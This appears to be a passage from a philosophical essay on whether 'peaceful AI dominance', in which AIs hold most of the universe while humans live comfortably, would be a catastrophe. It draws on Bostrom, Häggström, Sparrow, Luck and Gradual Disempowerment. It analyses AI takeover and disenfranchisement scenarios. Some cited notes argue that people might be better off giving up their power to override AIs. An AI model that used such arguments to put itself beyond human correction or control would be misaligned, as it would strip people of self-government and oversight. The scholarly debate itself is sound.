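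In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) propose a similar division between humans and AIs. They discuss "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans can. A digital mind might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, need no food or housing, and feel intense pleasure without the boredom that humans evolved to feel. Digital minds could also copy themselves as fast as anyone could build hardware. On a simple utilitarian view, once such minds existed, humans would have to hand over everything they own to them.

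Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources:

- **Policy A:** humans get everything.
- **Policy B:** super-beneficiaries get everything.
- **Policy C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For an ordinary human, they suggest, C may be more than 90% as good as A, because 0.01% of an astronomical fortune is still far more than all the wealth people have today. Both sides would do well to trade some chance of their favourite policy for a better chance of C. Policy C also hedges against moral error, since giving everything to either side would be terrible if that side turned out to matter less than people thought.

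This division would be more generous to humans than peaceful AI dominance is likely to be. A 0.01% share of 4 billion galaxies is 400,000 galaxies. If value is logarithmic in the number of stars, that share would give humans 81% of the value they could get from the whole endowment, compared with 1.5% if they kept only the Sun.

The argument for policy C also relies on the super-beneficiaries living extremely good lives. A human who wants as many good lives as possible can be happy with the policy, because the other 99.99% of the universe produces what they value. If the AIs felt nothing, the same person would see that 99.99% as wasted. Shulman and Bostrom note, however, that many people who value creating good new lives would see a failure to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe. For them, a human-directed future that followed policy A and never created such minds could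 be as great a loss as peaceful AI dominance.

A small percentage can also hide a large loss. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that wants to convert the reachable universe into whatever produces the most pleasure, and said he would be inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans, since this would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the good. Häggström, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), objects that the other galaxies are irrelevant to this choice, because the same thing happens there either way. The Milky Way might hold either 10^24 thriving people or 10^45 even happier beings. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admits that he too would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans, but doubts that this is consistent with giving morality great weight.

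His objection applies equally to the human side of a bargain. Most people being satisfied doesn't help someone whose moral goals are linear, because they care about how much good happens in the galaxies that humans gave up. Trade is unlikely to help them much, either. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that two sides with linear goals can gain a lot from trade only if the same resources can serve both, for example by supporting a society that is both blissful and wise. If each side's best use of a galaxy is very specific, neither can do much better than keep its own galaxies. Humans with linear goals who own one star would therefore have little to offer AIs that also wanted as many galaxies as possible.

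Even if few people have such goals, a division that suits everybody else may not be good enough, because people who care only slightly about a shared goal could still have devoted most of the universe to it. *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a society of happy strangers, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, they would all fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves. If they agree to create happy societies instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold improvement by their own standards. They would need a way to stop individuals from breaking the agreement, such as taxes, and the agreement would fail if people spend a fixed share of their wealth on moral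 goals whatever the returns. If such an agreement could work, peaceful AI dominance would deprive ordinary, mostly selfish people of the chance to make it.

The same preferences suggest how AIs could acquire the universe through ordinary trade. *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that people whose wants are easy to satisfy will sell most of their resources to those who always want more, because distant galaxies are risky assets that might already be occupied. A person who still needs a home and medical care could sensibly trade a claim to a remote galaxy for both. But *Convergence and Compromise* points out that such people become much harder to satisfy once they are rich, because the only desires they have left are ones that can never be fully met. They might therefore sell their galaxies while they still lack things on Earth and later want them back.

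## The case for judging by the welfare and security of people

Someone who sells a galaxy to pay for a home and medical care may later regret it, but most of the people who could have lived there will never exist, so they can't regret the sale. Their unlived lives count as a loss in the argument from lost potential only because of its fourth premise, that value is impersonal. Without that premise, peaceful AI dominance can look like one of the best things that could happen to people.

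### Whom does an empty galaxy harm?

The philosopher Derek Parfit summed up the person-affecting intuition as "what is bad must be bad for someone". Another philosopher, Jan Narveson, said we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states the intuition as the claim that one future is worse than another only if it is worse for at least one person who does or will exist in it.

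If we judge peaceful AI dominance by the welfare and security of people, the absence of those who might have lived around distant stars does not make it worse. They never exist, so they are not deprived of anything in the way that a living child is deprived by growing up without a school.

On a person-affecting view, people who are not alive today can still matter. If someone filled the galaxies with miserable people, their misery would count because they would exist in that future. The same goes for AIs if they are conscious. People who hold this view can therefore condemn an AI civilisation that relies on suffering workers. They might also object to taking galaxies away from contented AIs, because those AIs would be worse off.

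The view also fits how most people think about having children. A couple who stop at two have not wronged the third child they could have had. If unlived lives were a loss in the same way as ruined ones, the couple would have a strong reason to keep having happy children, even if this made life much harder for the two they already had. Most people would reject that conclusion, and they might also refuse to give up safety and comfort so that strangers could exist around other stars.

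Defenders of the view must avoid claiming that adding a person leaves a future exactly as good as before. The philosopher John Broome rejects that claim because it implies something plainly false. If an empty galaxy were exactly as good as one full of fairly happy people, and also exactly as good as one in which the same people were very happy, then the two full galaxies would be equally good. The encyclopedia's test avoids this problem because it only limits when one future is worse than another. Someone who accepts the test can deny that peaceful AI dominance is worse than a human-directed future without claiming that the two are equally good.

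### The non-identity problem

The best-known objection to person-affecting views starts from an example of Parfit's. A community decides to use up its natural resources instead of conserving them. For the next two centuries, people live slightly better than they would have otherwise. After that, life is much worse, though still worth living.

The community's choice not to conserve its resources seems wrong, but it is hard to find anyone it harms. A large change in policy affects whom people meet and when they have children, and conceiving even a moment later very probably means a different sperm cell and so a different child. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so they cannot complain that the policy made them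 worse off.

Handing the economy over to AIs would probably change daily life at least as much as railways did. Within a few generations, no one alive under peaceful AI dominance would have existed without it. If the AIs were stingy and after two centuries left people with lives barely worth living, this would be no worse for those people, by the encyclopedia's test, than a human-directed future in which they never existed.

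This is awkward for anyone who thinks the scenario is acceptable because people live well. For later generations, the principle behind that verdict does not depend on people living well, so it implies that the stingy version is acceptable too.

According to Elliott Thornley's *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, a growing number of philosophers accept this result and think it is permissible to create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. Others have constructed "wide" person-affecting views that avoid it. One way is to compare whoever is born in one future with whoever would have been born in their place in the other.

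On a wide view of this kind, the stingy version would be objectionable because its people fare worse than the people they replaced. But the comfortable version could still be acceptable. If ten billion people live equally well in both futures, the extra people in the human-directed future have no counterparts who are worse off. This is probably the best form of the person-affecting case for peaceful AI dominance, because it gives weight to people's welfare in every generation but not to their number. Thornley doubts that such views succeed, and uses the non-identity problem to build a new dilemma for person-affecting views in general.

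Impersonal views have a well-known problem of their own. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, for a total of 1,000 billion. In another future, the same ten billion people live alongside 1,990 billion others, and everyone has a welfare of 1, which makes life barely worth living. The total is now 2,000 billion. If the best future is the one with the most total welfare, the second is better, even though the original ten billion people each have 99% less welfare. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

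The cosmic endowment makes the numbers far more extreme. Suppose each of its 4 × 10^20 stars supported ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. By total welfare, this universe would be 4 × 10^18 times as good as a single star whose ten billion inhabitants each had a welfare of 100.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers do not find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, or think nearly every credible theory implies some version of it. Others are pluralists, who consider both how particular people fare and how much welfare there is overall. A pluralist can count the unsettled galaxies as a real loss and weigh it against what existing people gain. So refuting the simplest person-affecting view does not show that this loss outweighs everything else.

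### Bostrom's surgery

A person-affecting view can favour building superintelligence even at enormous risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

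The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. It also sets aside what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. This is roughly a life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30.
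2. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then 1 divided by 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.
3. The launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately.

Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom extends the formula to cover quality of life. The last row below applies his formula to a case he does not list, in which AI doubles the quality of life but does not lengthen it.

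| Remaining life expectancy after launch | Quality of life | Highest risk at which launching still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Same as now | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 years | Same as now | 33.3% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 66.7% |
| 40 years | Twice as good | 50% |

In later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years. Bostrom also considers people who care less about distant years, or who value each extra year less as their lives get longer. These changes usually lengthen the best delay, but rarely by much unless the risk is high and safety improves slowly. He tentatively advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when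 researchers can test the actual system.

Giving extra weight to the worst off favors launching advanced AI sooner, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a launch, and many of them could not survive a long delay. This is a strong consideration in favor of the person-affecting view, since the people harmed by waiting exist today, and many are already suffering.

Bostrom says *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not support any particular policy on its own, and that he left the impersonal analysis for future work. In a note above the forum version, he adds that this work "might never get done". The omission is large, because in 2003 he argued from an impersonal standpoint that a small reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of millions of years.

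### Why AI dominance would count as a success

The model's only inputs are how long people live and how good their lives are, so it makes no difference who owns the galaxies or decides what happens to them. Peaceful AI dominance would therefore count as a successful launch if AIs cured ageing and kept people comfortable.

Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of causing extinction, a 75% chance of leading to peaceful AI dominance and a 5% chance of leading to a human-directed future. If people would live another 1,400 years in either of the last two outcomes, their expected remaining life is 80% of 1,400, or 1,120 years. Swapping the probabilities of those two outcomes doesn't change this figure. But on a linear impersonal view that gives a human-directed future 100 points and the other outcomes practically none, the swap would raise the expected score from 5 to 75.

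Bostrom nearly draws this conclusion. He explains that the risk in his model is human extinction, and that many people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. The highest tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore exceed 97%, "plausibly as high as 100%". People might rationally launch a superintelligence that was certain to have the wrong goals, provided it was likely enough to let them live long and well.

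This does not show that Bostrom thinks peaceful AI dominance is a good outcome overall. He has told critics that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, though it might be part of a more plausible view. The paper shows what follows if we count only the lifespans and quality of life of people alive today, including that losing the universe does not count as a harm.

### Objections to the model

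In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. Critics noticed an uncomfortable implication of this. Under the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, and both are better than not launching if survivors live about 1,400 years each. Before anyone knows who will survive, each person can expect 42 years either way, slightly more than the 40 they have now.

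Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The first gamble is arguably even worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have children or rebuild. Anyone who gives future generations even a little weight should find the gamble at least as hard to accept as the killing.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing technology to advance, and that a random massacre would make lifespans extremely unequal even if everyone had the same chance of surviving. These replies are reasonable, but they rely on considerations that the model leaves out.

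The objection shows that a calculation of expected life-years can miss something of great moral importance. It does not apply directly to peaceful AI dominance, in which nobody is killed. But if the model assigns the same value to a shared risk and a massacre, its omission of who owns the universe is weak evidence that ownership does not matter.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects more strongly to what Bostrom chose to study. He calls Bostrom's statement that impersonal questions can wait a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom distance himself from reckless advice by saying that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the advice literally, and that superintelligence may arrive before Bostrom does the other half of the analysis.

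Häggström's main philosophical objection to Bostrom's model is that it replaces people's preferences with their well-being. Bostrom discusses people who care about their children or parents, but concludes that these concerns roughly cancel out because the young and the old care about each other. Häggström says this leaves out preferences about people who are not yet alive. He argues that since he exists now and cares about future generations, an analysis of what matters to existing people should include what he wants for those generations.

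Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept large risks of death in return for a thousand years of life, though he offers no survey. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that the paper does not mention consent.

This objection also applies to peaceful AI dominance if nobody chose the overall result. Even if everyone ended up happier, a process that ignored what they wanted could still have wronged them.

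In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov doubts that many people really support fast AI development because it could save those alive today, since there is so little interest in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. By the arithmetic of Bostrom's simple model, a 3% chance of waking up to 1,400 years of life would give someone who would otherwise be gone 42 expected years. But people who support fast AI development for this reason could still reject cryonics because they think revival is impossible or dread waking up among strangers. Even so, cryonics is a way to try to save people alive today without racing to build superintelligence.

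### Human security

People can also judge the scenario by how secure their lives are. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994* introduced the idea of human security, which concerns the safety of people rather than of territory. According to the *Human Development Report 2014*, the original definition included both safety from constant threats such as hunger, disease, crime and repression, and protection from sudden, harmful disruptions to daily life.

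In Resolution 66/290, *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2012), the UN General Assembly set out a common understanding of human security. It says that people have a right to live in freedom and dignity, and that everyone is entitled to freedom from fear and want. It also calls for protection and empowerment, and for people to have an equal opportunity to "fully develop their human potential".

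| Element of human security | Under peaceful AI dominance |
|---|---|
| Freedom from want | Met |
| Freedom from fear | Met, as far as real dangers go |
| Protection | Met, mostly by AIs |
| Empowerment | Met only in local matters |
| Dignity | Disputed |
| Opportunity to develop one's potential | Met for most present ambitions, but not unlimited ones |

People can be safe without being free from fear. UNDP's *2022 Special Report on Human Security* found that people's sense of security was low in almost every country, including the richest. Some of those with the best health, wealth and education were more anxious than they had been ten years earlier. People under AI dominance might likewise worry about what would happen if the AIs changed their minds, however well the AIs had treated them so far.

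Whether people would have dignity under peaceful AI dominance depends on what dignity requires. In *Evolution of Thinking and Research on Human and Personal Security 1994-2013*, Gasper and Gómez (2014) include adequate health and education, a basic income, and a dignified, accepted place in society among the basic requirements for living as an autonomous agent and a responsible citizen. People could have all of this among themselves under AI dominance. But someone who thinks dignity means not living at another's mercy would say that they lacked it.

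Empowerment is a more serious gap. Gasper and Gómez mention "securitability", a term from a report on Latvia for people's ability to establish, maintain and restore their own security. Humans in this scenario might be extremely secure but have very little securitability, because they would have few resources to protect themselves if the AIs stopped protecting them.

Losing the galaxies would still not be a failure of human security. Gasper and Gómez explain that the concept covers the stability of basic necessities, not of all riches. It does not cover a billionaire's speculative profits, for example, and a claim to a distant galaxy seems more like those profits than like a meal or a clinic. The resolution also refers to the potential of individual people, whereas Bostrom and Ord want to protect the potential of humanity as a whole, including people who may never be born.

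This makes human security a good standard for judging whether people are deprived but a poor one for ranking futures without deprivation, because one world could meet every requirement and still be far worse than another that also did. A defender of peaceful AI dominance can use the UN standard to show that people would have most of what they need, but would need a further argument to show that nothing else very important was missing.

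### What living people could still lose

The person-affecting case so far relies on the assumption that people who live safely and comfortably lose nothing when AIs take the rest of the universe. Nesov disputes this, arguing that a small share of resources would limit how far people's minds could grow and how long they could last.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that long after the stars have burned out, the remaining resources will run short. People with a tiny share would then have to shrink or stop existing sooner than they would with a larger one.

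The limit is extremely high by present standards. With the figures Bostrom used in 2003, computers powered by one star could run 10^25 human minds. If ten billion people shared the Sun equally, each would have enough computing power for 10^15 human minds. A person who wanted to learn every language, master every instrument and read every book would need far less than that.

Nesov's limit also wouldn't affect someone who lived for 1,400 years. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, long enough for more than three million such lives one after another. But 1,400 years is Bostrom's figure for the average lifespan if people always died at the rate healthy young adults do today. He notes that people who uploaded their minds to computers and kept backup copies could live vastly longer, and they might eventually reach Nesov's limit.

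Whether the limit would be a loss depends partly on whether more life remains valuable to someone who has already lived a very long time. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which a person who has reached about seventy gains little from living longer. He rejects it, asking why extra years should stop being valuable after seventy if people are healthy and have much to look forward to. One could ask the same question after seventy billion years. Bostrom's reason for valuing radical life extension therefore also gives some support to Nesov's complaint about the limit.

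Bostrom's assumptions can make the loss look either huge or negligible. In one model he uses a diminishing-returns parameter of 0.26, taken from research in health economics, so the value of a life grows as its length to the power 0.74. Someone who lives a thousandth as long as they could have then gets only about 0.6% of the possible value. But he also often discounts the future by 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life three centuries from now counts for about one eight-thousandth as much as a year today, so a limit that takes effect after billions of years hardly matters. Neither figure was designed for choices about lives of this length, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

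The cosmic endowment can therefore matter even to someone who counts only people alive today. If roughly eight billion people divided 4 billion galaxies equally, each would get half a galaxy. Anyone who could keep benefiting from more resources would lose almost all of that share under peaceful AI dominance. These people could justifiably complain, so it would be wrong to say that leaving the galaxies unsettled harms nobody.

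The complaint is smaller than the one in the argument from lost potential, because it does not include the enormous number of people who would never be born. It also depends on what would have happened otherwise. A life limited to 1,400 years is a wonderful gain for someone who would have died in 40 years, but it could be a severe loss for someone who would have had an open-ended life in a human-directed future.

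Suppose people alive today can either have peaceful AI dominance now and live 1,400 more years each, or wait 50 years for a human-directed future. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 29% of them would survive the wait, and the average person would live through about 29 of the 50 years. Waiting would increase their average life expectancy only if the survivors could then expect more than about 4,800 further years each. It would be far worse for them if the human-directed future also offered 1,400 years, and much better on average if it offered a million. Even then, most of them would die before it arrived.

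The endowment could also matter to living people who want nothing more for themselves. Someone might hope that their descendants will settle the stars, or that humanity will keep deciding its own future. If a person's life goes worse when their deepest hopes fail, peaceful AI dominance could harm them even if they remain comfortable. This view of well-being is disputed, especially when the hopes fail after the person's death or without their knowledge.

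It is also unclear how strongly people hold such hopes. Governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, but they spend far more on their present citizens' needs. On a person-affecting view, losing the galaxies could be an existential catastrophe only if living people could benefit enormously from them or cared intensely about what humanity does with them.

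## Loss of freedom and self-government without coercion

One objection to peaceful AI dominance is that humans would no longer govern themselves in the matters that affect civilisation most. This objection doesn't depend on how many people could have lived around other stars, or on how value grows with resources. It would apply even if the universe were only the solar system and AIs owned most of it.

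### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain more years to do what they want. So humans wouldn't necessarily become powerless if AIs became powerful, and anyone who argues that they would has to explain how.

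Bales distinguishes three forms that human disempowerment could take.

| Form | What humans lose | Under peaceful AI dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | The capacity to build a good daily life | Absent |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the decisions that shape civilisation | Present |
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | Depends on whether unused power counts |

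The scenario assumes that people have homes, friends and projects but that AIs make the large decisions, so people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales describes a very similar case, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans govern their own share and have no say in anything else.

He suggests two reasons why AIs might leave Earth alone. They might care slightly about human flourishing, or humans might have weapons so destructive that taking Earth would not be worth the risk. In the second case, people would still be disenfranchised, but it would be odd to say that the AIs dominated them, because people could retaliate. People would have no such protection under peaceful AI dominance, because the AIs would hold decisive power.

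Bales leaves open whether it would be bad for humans to keep only Earth. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether the AIs build something morally desirable, and partly on whether morality calls for devoting as many resources as possible to good ends. It may also depend on when we ask. If humans and AIs already lived together, and the AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for the AIs to have most of the influence. But people still deciding whether to build those AIs could reasonably prefer not to, just as a club may decline to admit new members who would outnumber the existing ones, even though it couldn't fairly deny them a vote once they had joined.

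Disenfranchisement would also take very little power from any one person. If ten billion people had an equal say over the future, each would have one ten-billionth of it, too little to notice losing. But people who campaigned for the vote rarely expected their own ballot to decide an election. They wanted the protection and standing that come with having their wishes count. AI dominance would deprive people of these only if they would have had them in a human-directed future, and they might not. As Bales points out, a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is quite different from a democracy's.

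### Freedom as having no master

Whether people would be free under peaceful AI dominance depends on what freedom is. On the familiar account, which philosophers call negative liberty, people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they want. Comfortable humans under AI dominance could be very free in this sense.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defends an older, republican account, on which people are free only if nobody could stop them at will. In the passage Sparrow quotes, Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses Pettit's image of a bridled horse whose rider lets it wander. The horse goes where it likes, but only as long as the rider chooses to let it.

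Interference is arbitrary, in the republican sense, when nothing forces the interfering party to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. A tax imposed by a king who answers to nobody is arbitrary even if the king is wise and the rate is low, but the same tax is not arbitrary if citizens can challenge it in public and vote out the government that imposed it. Republicans can therefore accept laws made by an accountable government while still objecting to being subject to a master.

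Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which says that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery because none of them depends on another's goodwill. A poor citizen can pass the test in front of a rich one if the law protects both.

The test works less well for this scenario than for ordinary life because it relies on people having an accurate sense of how much power others have over them. After centuries of kind treatment, people might feel at ease with the AIs even though the AIs could still do whatever they wanted to them.

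### Why a friendly AI would still be a master

Sparrow applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. Luck sets the argument out in formal premises, which we can condense as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything with the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, even if it never interferes.
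4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.

It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most objections concern the fourth premise. One is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for people, so its interference would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest it.

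Sparrow says power must be "hostage to reason". Those who hold it must justify what they do, and people who remain unconvinced must be able to stop them, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one, so it would seem to fail this second condition even if it asked people what they want and carried out their decisions, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in the civil service idea and agrees that AI can often be a tool for human purposes.

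Sparrow thinks people would not be free even if the AI's designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm people if it wanted to. In his view, only an AI unable to act against human interests would leave people free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and is unsure whether a machine with hardwired limits on its desires would count as an agent. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of what is good for people might be wrong.

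Sparrow expects this dependence to affect daily life. People would try to please the AIs, as employees do with an unpredictable boss, and would find it harder to plan while worrying about how the AIs might react. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but regards that prospect as a threat. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

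If Pettit is right about freedom, the argument applies fully to peaceful AI dominance, but it may also apply to a human-directed future. AIs in that future might run the power stations, farms and defences. Even if they obeyed every instruction, people would be at their mercy if the AIs could stop obeying whenever they chose. By Sparrow's standard, people in a human-directed future are free only if the AIs are unable to turn on them, or if people keep some means of stopping them. Disenfranchisement is a better reason to prefer that future, because humans would at least be making the decisions.

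Humans may also have some protection from AIs' whims without having the power to revolt. Bales notes that AIs could set up institutions among themselves that limit what any of them can do to humans. Human minorities already rely on similar protections. A group that makes up 1% of a country cannot overthrow the state alone, so its freedom depends on courts and on other citizens' willingness to uphold the law. If humans could bring complaints before institutions that AIs reliably obeyed, their position would be closer to a protected minority's than to a pet's. They would still be worse off than the minority in one way, because its members can vote and hold office in the state that protects them.

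### Would God be a master too?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the superintelligence with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, since it would always know what is best and nothing irrational could tempt it to do otherwise.

Sparrow's replies all seem to apply to God as well. If benevolence doesn't make an AI's power acceptable, it doesn't make God's acceptable either. God might consult people before acting, but they could never remove God from power. Nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. And if God counts as an agent even though God can't want anything wicked, an AI could presumably be an agent even though it can't want anything unfriendly. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist. Luck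 thinks that people who would be glad if God existed must reject one of the argument's premises.

He adds that the same reasoning would apply to an alien civilisation powerful enough to interfere with us and too kind to do so without good reason. It would be odd to wish that no such civilisation existed.

The parallel is close in terms of power but weaker elsewhere. Swinburne's God is good by nature, whereas an AI is friendly only if its makers succeeded in building it that way. Luck himself is not very confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Also, people decide whether to build AIs but not whether God exists. Someone could be glad to find that a wise ruler already exists and still think it wrong to install one over everybody else.

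Under peaceful AI dominance, the AIs also want the stars for their own projects, so their interests conflict with ours in a way that God's, as usually pictured, do not. This makes them harder to trust than a powerful being with nothing to gain from our loss.

Some people would dislike living under a divine ruler, however good, so they can accept Luck's comparison and still keep Sparrow's conclusion. For everyone else, the comparison is good evidence that they object mostly to the risk of a bad master and only partly to having a master at all.

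### How much freedom is best?

Luck's own solution is to revise the first premise. He imagines two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and frightened, and plans to strike first at any alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxury. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humans end up destroying or dominating all sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops them. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity.

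He concludes that people should want optimal freedom, as much freedom as they can have while something can still interfere for the right reasons. Interference must be worth the loss of freedom. Someone should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

Luck draws support from Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some arbitrary power over their children because removing it would deprive children of more important things, including adequate care and intimacy. She adds that parents should still choose the least dominating arrangement they can.

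This is persuasive as a defence of a guardian that can veto atrocities. Peaceful AI dominance goes much further, because the AIs own nearly everything and make all the large decisions, including those that would harm nobody. An AI could prevent an attack on an alien civilisation without deciding how every galaxy is used. By Gheaus's standard, a human-directed future in which AIs could block atrocities would be better, since it would have the same benefit with less domination. Children also eventually leave their parents' control, while humans would never leave the AIs' control under peaceful AI dominance. Luck doesn't claim that adults are as immature as children, but his argument would need a claim like that to justify such a complete loss of control.

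### Losing the choice of ends

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, say it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity were permanently disempowered, meaning that people could not "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They think so partly because they expect human welfare to erode as well, which this scenario excludes. But they also consider "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero.

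They write that this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life were no lower than it is now, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards goals of its own choosing.

Their picture of a well-run state under relative disempowerment shows how pleasant the loss could be. Crime and petty corruption fall, and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. The state no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them. Because its security systems can predict and prevent unrest, the streets are safe, but citizens can no longer overthrow the government.

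Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of this loss to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, and their cultures are in some ways more vibrant, but those cultures are marginal within the states around them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that a human culture in a similar position would not obviously be bad in itself, but people would be much less able to steer it.

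The remark about potential matters most for judging peaceful AI dominance, but the paper makes it only briefly, citing Ord and not arguing for it at length. The remark also relies on a particular idea of potential as the power to choose. On that reading, humanity would lose its potential even if the AIs happened to pursue exactly the ends that people would have chosen.

The paper's point about correction is harder to dismiss. Societies discover and correct mistakes through voting, strikes and protests. If these methods stop working, an unforeseen mistake could last indefinitely. Even people who care only about results therefore have a reason to value self-government.

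### Handing decisions to better judges

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, questions the assumption that it is bad to hand decisions to AIs. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AIs aligned with human interests could do better in each respect. People might gain effective control, because they would get what they want more often. The author thinks refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake, and compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

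One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that it matters whom the AIs are aligned to. If a government's AIs serve the state as an institution, its human leaders will just rubber-stamp the AIs' decisions. If the AIs serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. The author also mentions Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Similarly, humans could formally own the income from AI companies without controlling it.

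Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. One was beheaded, another was deposed, and the rest gave way because they could see what might happen to them. This is a fair point about how the change happened, and it suggests that people rarely lose power gradually without a threat of force. But the example still shows that a person can have legal title to revenue without controlling it.

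The case for handing decisions to AIs is strongest when people can take them back. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice is still in charge, because the patient can ask for a second opinion or leave the hospital. If AIs ran everything on those terms, humans would still direct the future. Under peaceful AI dominance, people could not take decisions back, so a defender of the handover has to explain why people would never need to.

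That defence has some merit, because people could misuse the power to take decisions back. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AIs' judgement eventually fails badly, and that people who could intervene would then save 50 points of value on a scale of 100. The expected gain from keeping the power to intervene is 2.5 points. If there is also a 10% chance that people would intervene foolishly and destroy 30 points, the expected loss is 3 points, and they would do slightly better to give the power up. If the chance of foolish intervention is 5%, the expected loss falls to 1.5 points and they should keep it. Nobody knows the true figures, and the calculation ignores any value self-government may have beyond insurance against bad AI judgement.

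### Controlling AIs and controlling outcomes

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that most writers who worry about losing control mean control over AIs. Chin and colleagues think control over the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food, matters more. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably.

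One of the two kinds of control can exist without the other. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep, and people might likewise get what they want from a world full of AIs even if they could not restrain each one. People could also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if many companies relied on the same few AI models and those models all failed at once.

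The condition about foregone conclusions is important for peaceful AI dominance. Humanity wants the sun to rise, and it always does, but humanity does not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Likewise, if AIs kept people comfortable whatever people did, people would not control their own comfort.

| Goal | Can people set it and reliably achieve it? |
|---|---|
| Raise a family or build a town park | Yes |
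| Stay safe and well fed | They get it, but may not control it |
| Have a distant galaxy put to another use | No |
| Take back ownership from the AIs | No |

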